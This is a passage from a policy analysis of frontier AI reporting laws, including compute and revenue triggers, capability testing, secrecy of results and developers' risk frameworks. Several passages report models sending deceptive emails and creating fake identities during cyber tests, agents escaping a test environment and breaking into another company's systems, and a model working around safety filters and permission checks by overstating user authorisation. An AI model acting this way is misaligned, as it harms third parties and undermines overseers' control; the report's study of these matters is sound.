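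A trigger based on capability would come too late for any duty that applies before training. Heim and Koessler add that capabilities are hard to measure. Slightly rewording a question can change the results, and it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could also choose convenient tests or make its model underperform on purpose.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a company takes on legal duties by discovering that its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to look. That would be especially damaging to a reporting law, which is meant largely to reveal what models can do. The government could run the tests itself, but it would still need some way to choose which models to test.

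Capability is therefore more useful for adding duties than for deciding who must report. Heim and Koessler propose using compute first and capability tests afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously accept that some requirements might apply to a developer whose model clearly displays highly dangerous capabilities.

The number of users helps show how many people would be affected if a model failed or gave biased answers. But a user count doesn't capture the risks of internal use before release, or of theft, since thieves can misuse a model that has no legitimate users. A developer also can't know before training how many users a model will have. If it publishes the weights, it may never know, because anyone can run a copy. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar trigger, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but those platforms are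 already open to the public when the duties begin.

A regulator could also designate models individually, as the European Commission can. This can cover a small model that falls below every numerical threshold. But the developer may not expect the designation, and the regulator has to learn about the model before its developer has any special duty to report on it.

Designation also gives officials discretion, which companies may resist. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General use regulations to change which developers the law covered. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists removing this power among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology can now only recommend that the legislature make changes.

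### Three companies under each trigger

The three companies in this example are invented. A large laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, spends $8 billion a year on AI research and has $20 billion in revenue. A start-up trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations that is nearly as good as the laboratory's at finding and exploiting software flaws. It spends $150 million a year on research, has $20 million in revenue and serves 4,000 businesses in the EU. A cybersecurity firm has $600 million in revenue, spends $30 million on research and has 15,000 business customers in the EU. It fine-tunes another company's open model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, using a further 2 × 10^24. The fine-tuning makes the model very good at the same kind of hacking.

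| Trigger | Large laboratory | Frugal start-up | Fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations, under SB 53's definition | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53's compute and revenue tests together | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| More than $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
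| Dangerous hacking ability | Covered | Covered, if someone tests for it | Covered, if someone tests for it |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Designation by a regulator | Covered, if designated | Covered, if the regulator notices it | Covered, if the regulator notices it |

SB 53 does not cover the fine-tuning firm because of how the law defines a developer. Fine-tuning counts towards a model's compute, so the firm's model, at 2.02 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model. But according to the California Department of Technology, a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The firm used about a fiftieth of that. The company that built the original model may have had to report on it, but neither company has to report on what the fine-tuning added.

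SB 1047 would have covered some firms that modified other companies' models. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the threshold was $10 million spent on developing or modifying the original. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the compute for this firm's fine-tuning would cost about $1.4 million, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered the firm either. A good reason not to cover everyone who fine-tunes a model is that a popular open model may have thousands of modified versions, most of them harmless.

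A lower threshold could cover the frugal start-up, which already exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure California's AB 1 would adopt. But it would also cover many other companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with 81 above 10^26. And a start-up that achieved the same performance with 5 × 10^24 operations would fall below both thresholds.

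Defenders of compute thresholds expect such start-ups to be rare. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Caputo (2025), however, saw increasing evidence that developers were moving away from ever larger pre-training runs, which had let regulators keep track of the leading companies by tracking their chips. The more often developers come close to the frontier with relatively little compute, the weaker the case for a trigger based only on compute.

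### Why laws combine compute with money

Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost $35 million in 2026 and less than $18 million by late 2028. A fixed compute threshold would therefore cover smaller and smaller companies. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and describes California's yearly review as the intended remedy.

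Legislators could keep raising the compute threshold to spare small companies, but better algorithms make it possible to train equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. With a separate financial test, legislators can keep or even lower the compute threshold and still exempt small companies from the heavier duties. Companies with more money can also better afford audits and compliance staff.

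The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act defend its spending test partly on these grounds. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to substantial research investment lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likewise praises SB 53's combination of compute and revenue as clear and narrow, but warns that a fixed compute threshold will become a poorer proxy for the capability it was meant to capture. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on the company, but think that using compute to trigger company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step.

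The drawback of combining the tests is that a company can avoid the heavier duties by failing either one. A laboratory that spent $3 billion training frontier models but had no revenue would not be a large developer under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. It would have only the basic duties of any frontier developer, even if its model were the most capable in the world. A law could avoid this by applying the heavier duties to companies that meet either a revenue test or a spending test.

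Tests based on revenue or spending can also identify large developers late. SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer that had no revenue in 2026 and earned $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording reduces the delay by including planned spending, though outsiders would find a plan harder to check than a past year's accounts.

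Adding tests also creates more ways for state laws to differ. According to the Reason Foundation, a Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. The bill would probably cover the frugal start-up in the example, since it spends $150 million a year and its model would have cost about $21 million in compute at 2024 prices. The same start-up would have no duties under California's SB 53.

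Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary, and advise policymakers to provide ways to replace a threshold's metric as well as change its value. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold itself, but California's legislature would have to pass a law to change either the value or the metric.

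## The view that developers should report test results

To decide whether a new model needs tighter security, a slower release or a warning to banks and hospitals, an official has to know what the model can do. The official can't learn from the training compute or the company's framework whether a dangerous ability has appeared. Anthropic held back Mythos because of how well it attacked software in tests. With only a compute figure and a framework, an official would have known just that a large model existed and its developer had a policy.

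Politicians and companies have both called for more testing. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI has proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). There is also a case for the government to run some tests itself. Gold's CNN article *‘It feels like early COVID’* quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who points out that outsiders can't easily measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

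The main difficulty, which Heim and Koessler raised about capability triggers, is that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability. A model may fail a test only because it had poor tools or too few attempts. Danger also depends on things outside the test, such as who can use the model and how good the defences are.

### What the tests measure

General capability benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning that aren't tied to a particular threat. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A model with a high score is worth testing for specific dangers, but the score doesn't show that it could carry out an attack. A model trained mainly on DNA sequences could fail an academic exam and still help someone design a pathogen,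 so a low score doesn't show that a specialised model is safe.

Question sets on dangerous biology or chemistry are more directly relevant to a threat. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44%. This suggests that a model can give advice a beginner would otherwise need from an experienced colleague, but it does not show that the beginner could obtain the materials or do the work by hand.

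Low scores on these sets can mislead because a model gets no marks for questions it refuses to answer. Testers therefore often use a version with its safeguards turned off. Officials need scores from both versions, because the one without safeguards shows what a thief might get from stolen weights and the one with safeguards shows what a customer might get.

In capture the flag, a common cyber test, testers hide a string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system and the model has to retrieve it. Longer tests simulate an attack on a whole company network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic announced in April 2026, ten attempts at a simulated attack with 32 steps. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, and it did so in three of the ten attempts.

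Scores on long attacks can rise suddenly. A model that has a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and can't retry, will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9^32). If its chance at each step rises to 97%, it will succeed about 38% of the time. An official who saw only the first result might think the danger was remote when a modest improvement could bring it about. But nobody was defending AISI's simulated network, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

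Tests of autonomous work measure how much a model can do without help. Governments are particularly interested in tests of AI research, because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of its successors. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These tasks came from the company's own work, so another developer can't repeat the measurement. A high figure also doesn't show that research as a whole has become twice as fast, because people may still have to do the slowest parts. A low figure may reflect failures at a few kinds of task, which better tools would fix. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models.

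Such tests can also reveal behaviour that nobody set out to measure. In July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, and it traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. The number is therefore weak evidence of how often the versions sold to customers would do the same.

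The tests most relevant to officials' concerns are trials that measure how much a model helps a person. Researchers give the model to one group of volunteers but not to another, and compare how well the groups do. In a trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could not rule out a serious risk and released the model with stronger safeguards.

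A trial in a real laboratory gave a less alarming result. The research group Active Site tested 153 novices on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Of those given AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. These percentages represent about four people and five, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Much stronger models have also come out since. Good trials take months, while a company might allow only weeks for testing before a release.

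### How Mythos changed policy

In one test, Anthropic measured how often Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to attack a system. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software.

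The government's response went further than the company's. According to Gold, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both Mythos and its public version, Fable, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards. Associated Press' *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) describes how OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners in late June at the administration's request. Anthropic objected that the government's actions were overblown and had no basis in technical facts. Both companies eventually released their models widely.

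Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in the ability to discover them. Defenders benefit greatly from discovering unknown flaws, whereas an attacker may need only working code for a known flaw that many organisations haven't repaired. If the gain was mostly in exploitation, early access would help defenders less than the first reports implied, and they would have more reason to repair known flaws quickly.

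The case supports the view that officials can learn things from test results that they can't learn from compute. If the trend had continued, a model this skilled would have arrived around November 2026, but the tests showed that one existed in April. However, the government acted on its own worries about safeguards and a company's own results, without an agreed measure that could settle its dispute with Anthropic.

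### Testing in the United States

CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary. In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A few days later, CAISI deleted the announcement of these agreements. Gold reports that the White House had asked it to because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

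President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a group of agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

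A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence, so a company can decline to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that declines might be at a disadvantage for government contracts.

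The process covers only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 order also required companies to report red-team results on biological weapons. CAISI's role still includes voluntary, unclassified tests for biological and chemical risks, according to the renamed body's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials showed it to selected companies on 4 August, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it that day, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. During the 30-day review, a covered model must stay in a high-security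 environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer whose tests reveal a danger after release can withdraw a closed model but can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. It also means the framework doesn't cover the open Chinese models that Nolan says worry Washington most.

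Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results than testing an early one, but it comes too late to address some risks of internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another and sharing partial exploits. A review in the last 30 days before release would not have caught this behavior.

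By September, companies still had no clear definition of a covered model. One person told Axios that the government was in effect saying "you know what I mean" (Axios, *Scoop*, 9 September 2026). Companies were relying largely on memory because officials had not let them photograph the framework. The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the records (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The government then released 132 pages, but Marcus found that they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

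It is therefore hard to judge how the process has worked since August. Press coverage has not named any model that the NSA has designated, or tested and cleared. On 29 September the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is also voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept to it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation.

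The same investigation found that CAISI (now CAISSI) had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the halt in publishing as a pause while the administration carried out the June order. CAISI has continued to test models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on its findings.

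### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it has more resources than CAISI and publishes some of its results. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to ABC News, and has roughly a third as many staff. Levi and colleagues think Britain's arrangement gives the government a more established role in testing than the American one does.

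AISI still relies on the goodwill of foreign companies, since most frontier developers are American. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the US framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

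Under the EU's approach, a company can't avoid testing by declining an invitation, and the tests cover far more than cyber capability. The weakness is that the company usually chooses and runs the tests. The US process is voluntary, but when a company takes part, an intelligence agency does its own testing and can draw on secret knowledge of how real attacks work.

### Whether to publish the results

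ABC News compares AI testing to car crash tests, whose results US safety regulators publish. But a detailed AI test result could help an attacker, whereas nobody can use a crash-test report to make cars more dangerous. Publishing a test's questions and answers can also spoil the test, because if they end up in developers' training data, later models may score well by having memorized them.

Secrecy avoids both problems but makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. In November, even fewer officials were to be involved, because the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, was to take temporary charge of the national cyber director's office, which the NSA's director has to consult, according to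 DiMolfetta's *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (2026). Ropes & Gray adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet a classified threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria.

Epoch AI's review of Mythos could separate the model's gain in exploiting flaws from its uncertain gain in finding them only because enough evidence was public. If the results had all been classified, the public debate would have had to rely mostly on the conflicting claims of a company and a government.

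The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Many already have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. Using these assessors would help catch technical errors without revealing the test, but it would take more time, and the public would still have to trust people it could not question.

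A law can avoid most of the dilemma by treating the score, the test conditions and the test material separately. Attackers learn little from knowing that a model completed three attacks out of ten, but they could learn a lot from a transcript of one of those attacks. A developer could publish the score and conditions, and send the transcript and unpublished questions to the government. If even the score was sensitive, for example because it pointed to an unrepaired flaw, the developer could publish it once the flaw was repaired.

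### What one reported result could contain

The entries below describe an invented test of an invented model. They show roughly how much detail an official would need to interpret a single score.

| Field | Example | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Model A, the version planned for release, with safeguards off | Public |
| Ability tested | Attacking a company network without human help | Public |
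| Test | Simulated network, 32 steps, nobody defending it | Public; network design to government only |
| Conditions | Ten attempts, standard hacking tools, fixed computing budget | Public |
| Result | All steps completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Public |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from about 11% to 60% | Public |
| Comparison | Previous model: 0 of 10; skilled person: about 20 hours | Public |
| Result with safeguards on | 0 of 10, after two days of attempts to get around them | Public; methods to government only |
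| Tester | Outside firm, paid by the developer | Public |
| Consequence | Crosses the "high" level in the developer's framework; access limited to vetted customers | Public |
| Full record | Transcripts of every attempt | Government only |

The uncertainty field matters because ten attempts are very few. If a rival's model succeeded five times out of ten, its interval would be about 24% to 76%. That overlaps so much with the first interval that an official couldn't conclude that the rival's model was more dangerous. The conditions also matter, because a larger computing budget could raise the same model's score.

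## The view that developers should report how they manage risk

A test score matters in practice only once someone has decided how much ability is too much and what the company must do when a model reaches that level. Supporters of SB 53 want developers to make those decisions themselves, publish them and keep to them, and want the state to check that they do. CSIS sees signs that US states and other countries are starting to agree on this approach.

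### Why companies would write the rules

Bommasani and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act early, on thin evidence, may write useless rules, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them no time to respond. Bommasani and colleagues would therefore begin with laws that produce evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, defend SB 53 in the same way and expect further laws to follow it.

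The field changes quickly, which is another reason not to write particular tests into a statute. Anthropic had this problem with its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, named some tasks for testing how well a model works on its own and required a round of tests every three months. When Anthropic reviewed the first year, it found that it had replaced the tasks with ones it thought better, although the policy arguably required it to change the text first, and that it had finished one round three days late (Anthropic 2026). It then allowed itself six months between rounds, to avoid rushed work. By July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version.

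A legislature could hardly have kept up with those changes. But the same freedom lets a company relax a rule it finds inconvenient, and outsiders can't easily tell whether inconvenience was one reason for doubling the interval.

Developers also know more about their models than anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of tobacco and oil to argue that governments should draw on this knowledge but check what companies say. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately, but the company called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't attributing the same motives to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a leader of their group, also helped write the Carnegie report and has since joined Anthropic.

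Publication lets outsiders compare companies' practices, and requiring companies to follow the rules they publish lets the state punish those that don't. Bommasani and colleagues expect developers to compete on safety once everyone can see who does less. They think the cost would be modest because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* also presents disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later regulation, but asks whether the reports will "drift toward boilerplate".

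Even good evidence can take years to lead to a law. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues, who give this example, accept that society has only a fraction of that time with AI.

### What a framework contains

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets four thresholds at which it calls for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out disastrous sabotage. The last concerns AI that can automate the work of top research teams.

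Anthropic's definition of the research threshold is unusually precise. One way to cross it is for automated research to double the rate of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both their compute and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' gains in one year, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

The policy then lists safeguards for each threshold, including protection of the model's weights. It suggests guarding against opportunistic thieves with measures such as central control over outside software and updates. It recommends that the industry guard against well-funded teams with security close to the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

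A framework also has to specify how the company assesses risk and who decides. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve each report. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models create similar risks anyway, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Staff can report breaches anonymously. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and any of them could notice a misleading redaction.

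Anthropic calls this policy voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. That requirement presumably applies to the Frontier Compliance Framework, so working out which of Anthropic's promises California could enforce requires comparing the two documents.

### One risk, from threshold to release

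Anthropic calls its transparency report for a new model a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It runs to more than 200 pages, far more than California requires. It identifies which version of the model each test used and which outside groups took part, though Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

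For biological weapons, Anthropic compares the model with two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use a known type of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

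Anthropic used both automated tests and tests run by people. For CB-2, one automated test involved designing RNA sequences, and another involved predicting how well variants of a virus's protein shell would package genetic material. Neither test alone could show whether a model met the threshold, because the threshold covers a whole project, from designing a weapon to spreading it, and a model may be excellent at one step and poor at another.

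Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, urges the company to run more tests with people, develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and conduct independent risk assessments.

Because the model had crossed CB-1, the policy called for filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who can get exemptions, and continuing attempts to break the filters. Fable 5.1 received the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Such broad filters also block legitimate questions from biologists.

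Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 to everyone, but released Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations. It did the same with version 5.2 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic might still have released the model if it had found that the model had crossed CB-2. If a model does cross it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter and probably require the higher level of security on RAND's scale, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, separates out the safeguards that Anthropic promises whatever its competitors do. An official reading Anthropic's reports would need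 to make the same distinction.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its contractors' chats with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. Someone who had read only Anthropic's framework would have had no reason to suspect it. This is a good argument for requiring companies to report how their safeguards worked in practice as well as what they planned.

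### Models that stay inside the company

In the same risk report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model it calls Model 2. The model is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026), and The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. Under a law that required reports only at release, Anthropic would not have had to disclose anything about it.

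Employees may use a model with fewer restrictions than customers have. A model that helps train and test its successors could also corrupt the evidence the company later uses to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic's policy mentions both concerns. Bommasani and colleagues compare the internal use of models with biosecurity, where rules govern laboratory research even if nothing from it reaches the public.

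There is already some evidence of misbehaviour in internal use. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 before its release, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found that the model did this to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Even at that low rate, a company whose models produced ten million outputs a day could have up to a thousand cases daily.

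Information like this would belong in the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires. A useful summary would cover which unreleased models staff were using and for what, which systems the models could reach, how the company monitored them, and what it found. It would also need to compare the models with those already on the market, since officials can't look up an unreleased model.

The Reason Foundation worries that quarterly summaries will become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed. A fixed schedule can also be too slow. If a company began using a much stronger model the day after filing, the state might not hear of it for three months. Anthropic addresses this in its own policy by promising to publish an additional analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those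 it has already analysed. A law could add a similar rule to the regular schedule.

### Incident reports and safety cases

Incident reports show where a company's precautions failed or where it did not foresee a danger. Bommasani and colleagues cite the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. It accepts reports in confidence, which gives people less reason to hide mistakes.

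Much of the value of incident reports comes from combining them. A company may dismiss one strange event as a fluke, but an agency that receives similar reports from four companies can warn the rest. Bommasani and colleagues also want such a system to take reports from users, who may notice harm before the developer does. The 2025–26 lapse in Anthropic's biology filters would probably not have counted as an incident under SB 53 unless it had led to serious harm, so regular risk reports are still needed for failures of that kind.

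A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states the conclusion, divides it into claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. SB 53 doesn't require a safety case, but part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. That part addresses misalignment, meaning that a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

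This form lets critics see which step they disagree with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hidden misalignment is 2% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.8%. But a model that can hide its goals from testers may also be good at avoiding monitors. If the safeguards would fail against such a model 90% of the time, the risk is 1.8%, more than twice as high. A critic could make this objection without disputing anything else in a 186-page report.

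*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong that explains the report, points out that Anthropic argues less formally about biological weapons and automated research. An outsider would therefore find it harder to check those conclusions step by step.

### When each company sets its own thresholds

Two companies could report honestly on everything above and still leave an official unable to tell whose model was more dangerous, because companies define dangerous capabilities differently. Bommasani and colleagues quote several companies' thresholds from 2025. OpenAI's "high" level for biology was the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic's threshold required *significant* help, and it covered using a weapon as well as making or obtaining one. One of Google's thresholds for cyberattacks was help that made a serious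 attack at least ten times cheaper. A model that cut the cost of an attack from $1 million to $150,000 would fall below Google's threshold, since the attack would be less than seven times cheaper, but another company might reasonably call that help significant.

Anthropic accepts that this is a problem. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

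SB 53 may even reward vague frameworks. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must include, but requires the company to follow whatever it has written. A company that promises to test "when appropriate" is much less likely to break its promise than one that promises to test every month.

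Companies can also change their thresholds. In May 2026, about three months before publishing its judgement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold, saying the new version better matched the threat that concerned it. That may well be true, and anyone can compare the two versions because both are public. But a reader who saw "not crossed" in reports from before and after the revision could easily miss that the reports referred to different versions of the threshold.

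Supporters of disclosure can reply that a rule could set the minimum content of a report without setting the thresholds. For biological weapons, it could require each company to state whom a model would have to help, with what, and by how much to reach the company's threshold. The company would also have to report its test results, list the safeguards in use and any gaps in them, and name who made the final decision.

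Suppose two companies repeated Anthropic's 2025 trial, which measured how much access to a model helped volunteers plan a biological weapon, and both companies' models raised scores by the same amount. One company reports that its model has crossed its threshold, and the other reports that its model has not. If both had to publish the scores and define their thresholds, an official could see that the models performed alike and that the companies disagreed about how much danger was acceptable. Without those details, the official might conclude that the second model was safer. This argument is weaker if the companies run different trials, because their scores may not be comparable.

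At least one developer supports minimum content of this kind. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to test their models for four named risks and publish summaries of the results. They would also publish a safety framework, a system card with each covered model or major new capability, and a risk report at least every six months. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California has to decide early how detailed frameworks should be, because this is one of the choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

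Rules about content could also go out of date if they named particular tests. Bommasani and colleagues praise building codes, which are exact enough to limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, but those codes came from much trial and error, and AI testing has no measure as settled. For now, a rule would probably last longer if it fixed the questions companies must answer and let them choose the tests.

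In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech may also limit what a law can make companies publish. Bommasani and colleagues say that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information than a duty to disclose highly subjective matters. A test score or a list of working safeguards fits the first description fairly well, but officials may most want to examine a company's opinion that its remaining risks are acceptable, which fits it poorly.

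## The views that mandatory reports ask too much or too little

Some critics want reports to be voluntary or very narrow. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Others think mandatory reporting asks too little, because a developer could report everything honestly and still release whatever it liked.

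### Cost

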